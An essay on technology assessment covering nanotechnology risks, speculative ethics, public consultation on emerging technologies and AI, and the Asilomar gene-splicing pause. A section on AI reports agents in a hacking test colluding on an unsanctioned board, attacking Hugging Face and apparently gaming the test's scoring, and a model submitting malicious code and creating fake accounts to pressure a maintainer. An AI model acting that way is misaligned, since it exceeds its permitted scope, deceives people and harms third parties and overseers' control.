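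The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, came out the next month and called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. By 2007, according to The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, this was the only ethical or policy issue in nanotechnology on which a broad consensus was forming. In 2008, researchers in Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes.

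The British government commissioned the two academies' study in June 2003, a few weeks after newspapers had linked Prince Charles's worries about nanotechnology to grey goo. A member of the working group complained about those headlines in Physics World, but they may have helped to bring about the study that turned attention to particles, so grey goo did not necessarily delay this work. Nanoparticles were also an easier subject, because they existed, toxicologists knew how to test them, and regulators already had powers over chemicals.

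### Human enhancement and the "if" that disappears

After the NBIC report, philosophers spent years debating whether people should be allowed to buy better memories or much longer lives. Yet CONTECS found that human enhancement was among the areas where promises were furthest ahead of the science.

Alfred Nordmann, who had written the CTEKS report, objected to the whole debate. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised enthusiasts and opponents alike for arguing about an incredible future as if it were on its way. His argument runs roughly as follows:

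1. An "if-and-then" statement begins with a technology that might be possible and ends with a consequence that seems to demand attention now.
2. Nobody has shown that engineers can build the technology, and people who debate the consequence usually skip that question.
3. People have limited time for ethical questions, so time they spend on an imagined technology is lost to the ones already changing their lives.
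4. Ethicists should therefore stop debating the consequence as though it were coming, and examine the promise itself and the research that people are doing in its name.

The first two columns below give some of Nordmann's examples. The third adds a question that people would have to answer first.

| If | Then | Question to answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can link brains directly to machines | Machines that read minds will threaten privacy | What can a device learn from brain signals? |
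| Molecular manufacturing arrives within 20 to 50 years | Economies must prepare for abundance | Can anyone build an assembler? |
| Medicine can extend life indefinitely | Opposing the research amounts to murder | Does any treatment slow human ageing? |
| Machines act more and more on their own | Criminal law must hold them responsible | Who controls the machines now? |

The third row is the clearest example of the slide. If doctors could stop ageing, it would be reasonable to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of killing. But it doesn't follow that a person who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

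Nordmann contrasted these debates with the one on global warming, in which people first asked whether the trend was real and whether they could stop it. His example of a neglected present issue was deep brain stimulation. Surgeons were already implanting electrodes that relieved tremors and severe depression, and flicking a switch could alter a patient's mood.

He also argued that people cannot coherently judge an improved humanity, because they can judge it only by their present values. This seems too strong. Parents choose schools for their children without knowing what the children will value at 40, and they can still choose well or badly.

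The third premise, that ethical concern is scarce, is the weakest. Nordmann asserted it but did not measure whether the enhancement debate had diverted concern from deep brain stimulation or anything else. Philosophers' arguments about immortality did not prevent a consensus on nanoparticles from forming at the same time.

### When a mere possibility deserves attention

An unlikely outcome can matter if it is bad enough. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100 million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, ten times as many as an accident certain to kill 1,000. An assessor who studied only likely outcomes would ignore the larger of these two risks.

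Nobody can supply a probability, such as 1 in 10,000, for a machine that may be impossible. People can also invent endless disasters. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson noted that almost any action could provoke a social conflict that ends in war. But in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), he accepted some arguments from a mere possibility. For example, if a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough not to pull the trigger.

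Hansson proposed two tests. One, the *test of alternative causes*, is whether the outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Critics feared a "nano divide" between people with and without access to nanotechnology, but any useful new technology could create such a divide, so this is a poor reason to stop nanotechnology in particular. The test also applies to promised benefits. Nanotechnology might make desalination cheap, but so might biotechnology.

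The *test of alternative effects* is to ask whether the technology could just as plausibly have an opposite effect of equal importance. For example, brain implants might let someone control another person's behaviour, but they might also restore disabled people's control of their own bodies.

Grey goo does fairly well on the first test, because solar panels and vaccines do not carry the same risk. The second test revives the argument over Drexler's shield, which might save the biosphere or destroy it. Hansson offered the tests as a way to discard weak arguments. They cannot establish whether engineers could ever build what the remaining arguments describe, which requires studying the chemistry.

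Nordmann also faces a problem of timing, because an ethicist who waits for a technology to work may find, as Collingridge warned, that it has become too entrenched to change. Nordmann's answer was to look at what funders are paying for now. If a laboratory's grant rests on the idea that cells are machines that engineers can repair, people can question that idea without guessing when the repairs will begin. This works well for goals that researchers announce, but less well for unintended side effects.

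Visions also have effects before anyone knows whether they are true, as the NBIC report did in Europe. Armin Grunwald, who heads the German parliament's assessment office and has followed the dispute closely, quotes one research project's slogan, "Move away from speculative debate!" An assessor who followed it strictly would have no advice for a minister about to fund a speculative project.

### Vision assessment

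Vision assessment examines who holds expectations about a technology, what those expectations assume and what effects they have. Nordmann recommended that ethics begin with it. Grunwald, who did much to develop it, divided it into analysis, evaluation and "vision management", in which people decide what to do about the vision.

Nordmann's paper gives an example from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–machine interfaces. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could communicate at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits, or about five letters, a minute a few years later. The minutes also included a projection that patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

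In the analysis, the assessor separates facts from assumptions and asks who is making the promise. Here the facts are two measurements. The workshop was about the potential benefits of these devices, so its participants had some reason to be hopeful. They assumed that progress would continue, and perhaps also that spelling by concentration was a step towards sending thoughts.

**Evaluation.** The assessor then asks how well the evidence supports the vision. People speak at very roughly 150 words (750 letters) a minute, which is 150 times the later measured speed. If the speed keeps multiplying by 20 every four years, patients will reach the speed of speech in about seven years. If it instead rises by the same 9.5 bits a minute each year, they will need more than 600 years. Two measurements are not enough to tell which projection is right, so there was little evidence for the date of 2020.

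A funder practising vision management might support implants for paralysed patients, ask for yearly figures on their speed and errors, and put off rules on mind-reading until an implant can decode words a patient has not tried to say.

The optimists proved closer to the truth than a sceptic might have expected. In 2023 two Californian teams reported implants that let paralysed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute. These implants decoded attempts to speak, but in 2025 researchers at Stanford decoded some words that patients had only imagined saying, and tested a mental password to keep other thoughts private. By then mind-reading was a practical design problem that the researchers could address using a working device.

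Much of the confusion about visions comes from mistaking scenarios for forecasts. A forecaster gives a date or probability that others can later check. A scenario describes one way events could unfold, and planners need not think it likely. They usually write several and look for decisions that would work in most of them, as the CTEKS group did.

In 2006 a *Guardian* article described a world 30 years later in which people lived to 110 and routinely used brain implants. It called this the most conservative of a range of scenarios, but a scenario is not probable just because others are more extreme. Extra detail also makes a scenario more convincing, even though the detail cannot make it more likely. For example, a future with both brain implants and a life expectancy of 110 cannot be more probable than a future with brain implants.

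### AI risks that are no longer speculative

One of Nordmann's examples of bad reasoning was about AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was making a big assumption that could well prove false, so it was important to consider that intelligent machines might arrive within 50 years. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was treating the lack of proof that something is impossible as a reason to take it seriously, and compared this to how creationists shift the burden of proof.

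Nordmann was right that the inference is weak, since it would equally support preparing for grey goo. But later events have supported Bostrom's conclusion much more than Nordmann's criticism. An assessor in 2007 could have distinguished AI from grey goo only by studying the evidence on each. Anyone who dismissed both as speculation would have lost about 20 years of preparation for AI.

Two incidents in July 2026 made some of these risks concrete. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive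 seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

In the other incident, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a British government test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's staff later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

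For years, AI systems that deceived people or worked with copies of themselves against their instructions were hypothetical. Such behavior has now been recorded, so it deserves attention even on Nordmann's terms. The incidents are much weaker evidence about human extinction. Both began in tests of hacking ability, the British one with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, and people regained control. An AI that could permanently prevent anyone from regaining control would need abilities that neither incident demonstrated.

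The aftermath is also relevant to the last row of the table. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. The state argues that the company should have foreseen the attack. Although the machines acted on their own, the state sued their developer and did not need a new criminal code for robots.

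### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Nordmann's claim about scarce attention recurs in the debate on AI, where many critics say that talk of extinction draws concern away from biased software, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

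In one study, participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, participants were on the whole more worried about present harms than about extinction.

The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, because the researchers chose at random who saw which headlines. But concern about present harms held steady rather than rising, so the experiments did not show that one worry increases another. The title of one commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, therefore goes further than the evidence from these experiments.

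Survey respondents can also worry about ten things without dropping any of them, but a committee with time for two hearings has to leave something out. Nordmann was concerned with ethicists' time and the public debate they serve, and an experiment with headlines cannot measure either. A better test would track hearings, research grants or newspaper space over several years to see whether present harms received less attention when extinction received more.

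Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They find that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners might reasonably choose those subjects, but assessors should not judge the size of a risk by how strongly the public responds to it.

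AI companies also choose which possible futures to assess. Andrew Maynard, who earlier studied the risks of nanotechnology, examines how they do this in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026). He finds the companies surprisingly diligent in mapping the dangers of their models, but points to "orphan risks" for which their frameworks make no one responsible.

### Preparing for the worst, or for whatever comes

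The case for preparing specifically for extreme outcomes is that people could not recover from them. People can repair the damage from a power cut or a bank failure and write better rules, but they could not do this after extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. Anyone who gives such outcomes even a modest probability has reason to act now to prevent them, for example by funding research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or limiting the most dangerous experiments. Some of this work takes years, so it has to start before the danger is obvious.

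Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand shocks and adapt. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited to theSLOWER pace at which people and organisations change. In their view, many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They argue that this leads the critics to concentrate on slowing the technology and neglect everything else that might keep people safe.

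They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If so, a plan that relies on keeping such models out of the wrong hands will eventually fail. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected.

An advantage of resilience is that planners do not have to pick the right future. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better off whether the computers fail because of a criminal, a rogue AI agent or a bad software update. But a government with a limited budget still has to decide which shocks to prepare for, because hand-operated pumps are no help against an engineered virus. Resilience also does not answer the point about recovery, because it works only if enough of society survives to adapt.

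Kapoor and colleagues also consider the extreme case. Many forecasts of explosive progress depend on AI improving itself, so they have begun testing whether AI systems can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The team plans to repeat the tests with newer models, which is sensible because the results could change within months. People who fear the worst want the same measurements. They disagree with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how likely an irreversible failure is and whether governments could restrict the technology if they tried.

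Resilience is also getting harder to build in some places. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Once a utility has retired the staff who could run its pumps by hand, it cannot easily go back to manual operation.

The word "resilience" is becoming vague. ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* reports that more than 50 experts could not agree on a definition. Backup teams use the term to mean restoring files that an agent has deleted, while governance teams use it to mean having proof to show a regulator. The same article reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That much money will probably lead many researchers and software vendors to relabel their existing work as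 resilience, as chemists once did with nanotechnology.

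## Consulting the public before a technology is in use

Experts usually decide which possible futures to assess, and most other people first hear of a technology when it goes on sale. The Danish Board of Technology developed its consensus conferences in the 1980s to involve lay people earlier, and American researchers adapted the method for converging technologies twenty years later.

### The Danish model

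The board picked a subject that parliament would probably have to deal with soon. It advertised in newspapers or, in later years, wrote to a random sample of adults. From those who replied, it chose about 14 people, aiming for a mix of ages, occupations and regions.

The panel spent two weekends reading a briefing and drawing up questions, and had a say in which experts to invite. The conference was held in public over three or four days. The experts answered the questions and the panel cross-examined them. The members then wrote their report, often late into the night, and read it aloud the next day. The experts could correct factual errors but not change the conclusions. The board then helped to take the recommendations to parliament, the press and the public (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008, *National Citizens' Technology Forum*).

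Denmark's first conference, in 1987, covered gene technology in industry and farming. The Danish parliament then excluded genetically modified animals from its first biotechnology research programme. Richard Sclove, an advocate of public participation, credits the conference panel with this, but Denmark had passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986, so its politicians were already wary.

### The American forum of 2008

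The 2003 nanotechnology law named consensus conferences as one way to gather public views. In March 2008, the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which focused on anticipatory governance, joined researchers from North Carolina State University to try the method. Their National Citizens' Technology Forum was about using converging technologies to enhance human abilities.

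Denmark is small enough for one panel to meet in one place, but the American organisers set up six panels, in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California, and linked them online. They advertised for volunteers and paid $500 to each person who finished. About 350 people applied. Counts of participants vary because some dropped out. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) gives 86 at the start and 74 at the end, and the organisers' report uses the lower number.

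Participants first read a 61-page briefing, which a project manager from the Danish board and the director of an American nanotechnology policy project had checked for balance. It included fictional scenes that scientists had vetted for plausibility. In one, a brain chip loads information overnight, but its owner has to wear a magnetic cage around the head to sleep properly. In another, a company sequences the DNA in sewage to track people across a city.

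The six panels met in person for a weekend and then joined nine two-hour sessions online, where they agreed on questions and put them to five academic experts. On a second weekend, each panel wrote a report that all its members could accept. The organisers did not ask the panels to agree with one another.

All six panels doubted that regulation of these technologies would be effective. Some wanted a new agency, and others wanted a stronger Food and Drug Administration. All six also wanted more public information, including lessons in schools and more panels like their own. Five wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people, and five wanted fair access, safety monitoring and international standards. Five also called for public and private investment, so they were not asking for development to stop. Four wanted ethicists to have a formal role in decisions,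 and three wanted to protect people's right to refuse an enhancement.

Most of these requests are too general for an official to carry out or refuse. The request to put treatment before enhancement is more useful because a funder could apply it to a budget, though the two are often hard to distinguish.

### How opinions moved

Participants answered the same questionnaire before and after the forum. The table combines results from the organisers' report and from *Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011), written by the political scientist who ran the survey.

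| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat certain that benefits will exceed risks | 82% | 66% |
| Benefits exceed risks ("no opinion" allowed) | 23% | 46% |
| Risks exceed benefits ("no opinion" allowed) | 6% | 28% |
| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Individuals should pay for most enhancements themselves | 14% | 32% |
| Support implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
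| Support implants that send information between brains | 31% | 11% |

Confidence in the benefits fell from 82% to 66% on one question, but the share of people who expected a net benefit doubled on another. The likely reason is that many participants had no view at the start, and may have given a hopeful answer when a question required one. North Carolina State University's press release, *Study Shows Increased Education on Nanotech, Human Enhancement Increases Public Concerns*, reported only the fall. It omitted that optimists still outnumbered pessimists at the end, by 46% to 28%.

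The organisers reported that 98% of participants were hopeful both before and after, and that the share who were worried rose from 65% to 80%. These percentages leave out people who said they had no feelings about the subject, about a third of the group at the start. If everyone is counted, using Powell and colleagues' figures, the worried share roughly doubled, from 42% to 80%, and the hopeful share rose from 68% to 95%. Participants mostly went from having no view to having mixed feelings.

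The fall from 82% to 66% amounts to about a dozen people. That is probably too many to be chance, but the forum had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the discussions. Cobb acknowledges that talking to friends, or simply knowing that the event was coming, may have influenced participants. He also points out that the organisers did not select them at random, so the results cannot show what Americans in general would think after a month of study.

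The forum is better evidence of what small groups can do. Participants' average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3, and all six panels agreed on a report. Cobb found little sign that discussion pushed groups further towards what most of their members believed at the start, as sceptics such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein expect. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona panel moved that way, and only slightly. Four panels that began hopeful became slightly more so. But some of these comparisons rest on very few people (three in California for the question on worry). Few participants had strong views to defend, so a panel on abortion or immigration might behave quite differently.

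### The critics and the organisers' answers

The organisers told applicants that the panels would write recommendations for policymakers, but no policymaker had agreed to respond. The organisers argue that influence can be indirect. According to *The U.S. National Citizens’ Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a book chapter on the event, researchers briefed Congress's nanotechnology caucus in March 2009 and handed out summaries of the recommendations. The Colorado panel also wrote an open letter to its representatives in Congress. Neither the briefing nor the letter is known to have changed a policy. Schiff found that members of Congress tweet more about AI when the public does, but a forum of 74 people meeting at universities attracts very little public attention.

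Participants noticed the problem, and by the end they felt more capable of taking part in politics but slightly less likely to be heard. Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, report on interviews with the panel in Madison, Wisconsin. Of the 13 people whose recordings survived, only one clearly expected their report to have an impact. Another thought the panel was "more of an experiment than anything else". Cobb largely accepts this criticism and advises future organisers to secure a definite link to policy, as the Danes did.

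The volunteers were not very representative either. They roughly matched the country by sex and race, but 41% were liberal, compared with 25% of Americans, and only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27%. About 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally. The organisers replied that they had tried and failed to attract more applicants who were not Democrats. An official in a Republican state could still reasonably ask whether a more conservative panel would have wanted a new regulator.

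Powell and colleagues also question what the organisers meant by "ordinary" citizens. The organisers wrote in their handbook that they would exclude anyone who worked for or had invested in a business in the field, or who belonged to a group campaigning on it. They wanted people who would listen to one another and arrive without a position to defend. But people with no opinion are often those who care least, and excluding campaigners removes some of the lay people best able to challenge an expert. The rule did not work well in practice, since 14 participants said they worked for a business in the field.

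The rule was sensible if the organisers wanted to know what people would think after hearing the arguments, since that is a good reason to leave out those who have already made up their minds. But settling a dispute requires the people involved in it to be there. The forum was partly a research project and partly an attempt to advise policymakers, and the organisers never really chose between the two.

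The most damaging criticism is about who set the agenda. In two of the online sessions, participants raised more than 40 questions or comments about the environment, health and safety. They asked, for example, how factory workers might be exposed to nanoparticles and where the waste would go. Moderators repeatedly told them that such matters were outside the topic of human enhancement. Powell and colleagues later emailed the organisers to ask why, and received no reply. Two of these three critics had watched the Madison panel as independent observers, and the third had helped to run it. They therefore knew the event well, but saw only one site in person.

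Toxicologists and the Royal Society had already moved their attention from distant possibilities to nanoparticles. Many lay participants tried to do the same, partly because of their own reading, but the moderators steered them back to brain implants. Three of the panels still included environmental concerns in their final reports.

### A British dialogue with a budget attached

In 2008 Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, was planning to invite proposals on nanotechnology for healthcare. Before choosing among several possible lines of work, it consulted members of the public at workshops in London, Sheffield, Glasgow and Swansea.

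The participants liked research that would help people look after their own health, such as ways to detect disease early. They were warier of "theranostics", in which a device both diagnoses an illness and releases the treatment, because patients would have less control. The council considered these views alongside advice from scientists, and its call for proposals focused on diagnostics and targeted drug delivery.

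The evidence for this influence comes mostly from people close to the council, such as the physicist Richard Jones, who advised it. Scientists might also have favoured the same topics without the workshops. But the council had money to spend and a short list of options, so it could act on a preference among them. The American panels had discussed a much broader subject, and no one was waiting to act on their conclusions.

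Because the question was narrow, people at the workshops could help choose between kinds of nanomedicine but could not move the money to nurses or clean air. The CTEKS group had wanted planners to compare each technical solution with low-tech alternatives, and a research council that funds engineering and physics is badly placed to do that.

### Public deliberation on AI

Organisers have mostly consulted the public about AI after people started using it. In 2025 two broadcasters in Washington state, KNKX and Cascade PBS, obtained thousands of pages of chat logs showing how Everett city officials had used ChatGPT. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026) reports that their stories about the logs led to a civic assembly in Snohomish County, which includes Everett, on how the county government should use AI.

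The members were randomly selected residents who met over three weekends in spring 2026. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports 40 members at the start, whereas KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports 29. If both are right, more than a quarter dropped out, about twice the rate of the 2008 forum. The members wrote 35 recommendations on subjects including privacy, transparency, environmental effects and human oversight.

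This assembly had a clearer mandate than the American forum. According to the Daily Herald editorial *Help the county write rules for AI's robots*, the county council was to hold public hearings and then say which proposals it would adopt or reject, and why. The 2008 panels did not receive even a refusal with reasons. An outside body was to evaluate the process. In July 2026, council members told KNKX that they would consider making the recommendations law.

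Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a second exercise, which was stronger as research. In this Deliberative Poll, held in October 2025, organisers surveyed 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, gave them balanced information and time for discussion, and then surveyed them again. The poll also had control groups, which the 2008 forum lacked. Participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's law on algorithms that help make decisions about people, for example in hiring and lending.

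The poll's timing looked promising. Colorado had passed the law in 2024 but it had not taken effect, so companies had not fully adapted to it and legislators could still change it fairly easily. Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law, as Rose (2026) notes in *Toward Representative AI Governance*. It would be hard to credit the poll with this, because the governor had asked for changes when he signed the original law, and businesses had been pressing for them ever since.

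| Exercise | Timing | Who could act on it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish conference on gene technology, 1987 | Before most products | Parliament | Probably helped to keep modified animals out of a research programme |
| American forum, 2008 | Before most of the enhancements existed | Nobody had agreed to | A briefing in Congress and an open letter |
| British healthcare dialogue, 2008 | Before the research | The funder that organised it | Helped to shape a call for proposals |
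| Colorado poll, 2025 | After the law passed, before it took effect | State legislators, with no duty to respond | None established |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | After local officials had begun using AI | County council, expected to give reasons | Council considering 35 proposals in July 2026 |

Consulting people early seems to matter less than having someone ready to use the result. The American forum and the British dialogue took place in the same year and dealt with technologies at a similar stage, but only the British one was tied to a decision. Five cases are too few to prove this, and an organisation may also be more willing to consult the public when it expects to like the answer.

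Other deliberations on AI vary in the same way. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025, but the universities that organised the assembly cannot pass laws. After a three-month process, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, some of them about technology. The Commission said that these would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, but that commits it to very little. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, an idea that Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) welcomed. Irish governments have taken such assemblies seriously before, and one on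 abortion led to the 2018 referendum.

Rose, who worked on public consultation at Meta, argues that consulting the public also builds trust. He cites Taiwan, where public trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced digital tools for consultation and changed how it communicated. But in those years Taiwan also elected a new government and contained the first wave of Covid-19, either of which could explain much of the rise. Consultation may also reduce trust, since participants in the 2008 forum left with less faith that anyone would listen.

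None of these AI exercises gave the public a say in how companies build their models. Snohomish County can tell its staff when to use a chatbot, but it cannot change what the developer trained the chatbot to do. Developers have also experimented with consulting the public directly. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a research model to follow the principles they chose. The company remained free to ignore those principles in its products. Rose suggests a "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move from advising companies to overseeing them. To oversee a company, the council would need the power to bind it, which only a legislature or the company itself could grant.

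## Research pauses and safety rules set by scientists

Scientists sometimes restrict their own research before any law requires them to. In July 1974 eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until someone had assessed the risks. Their colleagues complied. Seven months later about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. People have called for similar meetings ever since, on subjects from stem cells to AI.

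### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA technology, means joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In December 1970 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, began work on one of the earliest attempts (Yi, 2025). She hoped to join bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object that the altered bacteria might carry tumour genes into a laboratory worker's gut. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed that part of the experiment.

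He then arranged a meeting on tumour viruses, held in January 1973, where experts found no evidence that any virus they worked with had caused cancer in people. SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and the several million people who received it showed no sign of extra cancers. One of the most cautious virologists came away less worried, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

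By then splicing had become much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut with it will join, whatever organisms they came from. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine genes for resistance to two antibiotics and put them into *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who met a few colleagues for a day in April 1974.

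In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, Berg and ten others asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. They also asked colleagues to think carefully before splicing any animal DNA into bacteria, and proposed an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed".

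### Why it held

Few laboratories could do recombinant DNA research in 1974, and their scientists knew one another. They shared enzymes and virus samples and met at the same conferences. A scientist who broke that year's pause on the research would also have gained little, because getting credit for a discovery meant publishing the method, which would have revealed the violation.

Most of the scientists also depended on the same funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was a major supporter of American molecular biology and gave grants to some European laboratories. Even without an open threat, a scientist could see that he might need the NIH's goodwill when his grant came up for renewal. In France, the officials who reviewed research grants imposed a similar pause that summer.

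Scientists also knew that a conference would reconsider the pause within months, and most of molecular biology could continue in the meantime. A laboratory that complied lost perhaps half a year on a few projects, as did its rivals.

Berg, the letter's main organiser, stresses trust instead in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004). The people who raised the alarm were the ones who most wanted to do the experiments, so the public had little reason to suspect their motives. This explains the good press better than it explains why rival scientists complied, including some who thought the danger was imaginary.

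One episode is not enough to tell which condition mattered most, but a later pause took place under much the same conditions. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They too were a small group that relied heavily on public money, and they also announced that the pause would end after 60 days, though it lasted a year.

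### The bargain at Asilomar

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until it was over.

Working groups had drafted rules for different kinds of experiment, and the strictest draft soon met objections. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without such detailed restrictions. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked which members of the group had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they had too little experience with such organisms.

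Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted biological containment. Laboratories already used filters and sealed cabinets to keep microbes in. Brenner wanted scientists to work with bacteria so weakened that they would die if they escaped. Much of the research could then restart before anyone knew whether it was dangerous.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers spoke about liability and government regulation. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled fifty years later that the scientists had heard a plain warning that if they did not act, others who knew less and cared less about their work would step in (Michigan Public, 2025). Fredrickson, who directed the NIH from 1975 to 1981, writes that the lawyers made the scientists more determined to agree on something.

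The organisers spent that night writing a statement. The next day, as the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen, but only four or five people voted against the statement. The deadline helped considerably in producing agreement. A new NIH advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

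The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), recommends matching containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It sets out four levels, from laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench up to airlocks, filtered exhaust air and compulsory showers. Containment was to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more. The participants also agreed to defer some experiments, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

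NIH (1976) announced full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They bound the agency's own laboratories and everyone working on its grants and contracts, but not private companies.

### One experiment under the 1976 rules

Suppose that in January 1977 a biologist with an NIH grant wants to find the human gene for insulin. She plans to cut up all the DNA from a sample of adult tissue, insert the pieces at random into *E. coli*, and search the resulting colonies for the one with the gene. Biologists called this a "shotgun" experiment.

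*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Singer, 1977) explains how to find the containment an experiment needs. Physical containment runs from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated maximum-security laboratory. Biological containment has three levels. EK1 is the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does not usually settle in a healthy gut. For EK2, scientists must weaken the bacteria or the DNA that carries the new gene, so that the gene survives outside the laboratory in no more than one in 100 million cases. EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals.

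The DNA the biologist is inserting comes from a primate, which puts it in the strictest class. Human genes are more likely than frog genes to cause harm in a human body, and human tissue may harbour viruses that infect people. Because she is inserting random fragments, she cannot know which genes any of her bacteria will carry. The guidelines therefore require either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. No one has yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so she has to find space in one of the few P4 laboratories or change the experiment.

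| Human DNA that she inserts | Containment required | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random fragments from adult tissue | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 | Unknown genes and possible hidden viruses |
| Random fragments from embryonic tissue | P3 with EK2 | Viruses are less likely |
| One fragment, 99% pure and free of harmful genes | One step lower, for example P3 with EK2 | Far fewer unknown genes |
| A thoroughly studied clone, shown to be free of harmful genes | P2 with EK1 | She knows what the bacteria carry |

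A rough calculation shows why the guidelines called for two kinds of barrier. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria. If it spills, and the EK2 system only just meets the standard, the human DNA will survive in about ten of them. Ten litres, the guidelines' limit for DNA known to make harmful products, would leave about 100,000 survivors. If the laboratory's filters and cabinets let out only one bacterium in a thousand, the expected number of survivors from the millilitre falls from ten to 0.01. This assumes that the two barriers fail independently, but a careless worker could defeat both by picking up the wrong strain and leaving the cabinet open.

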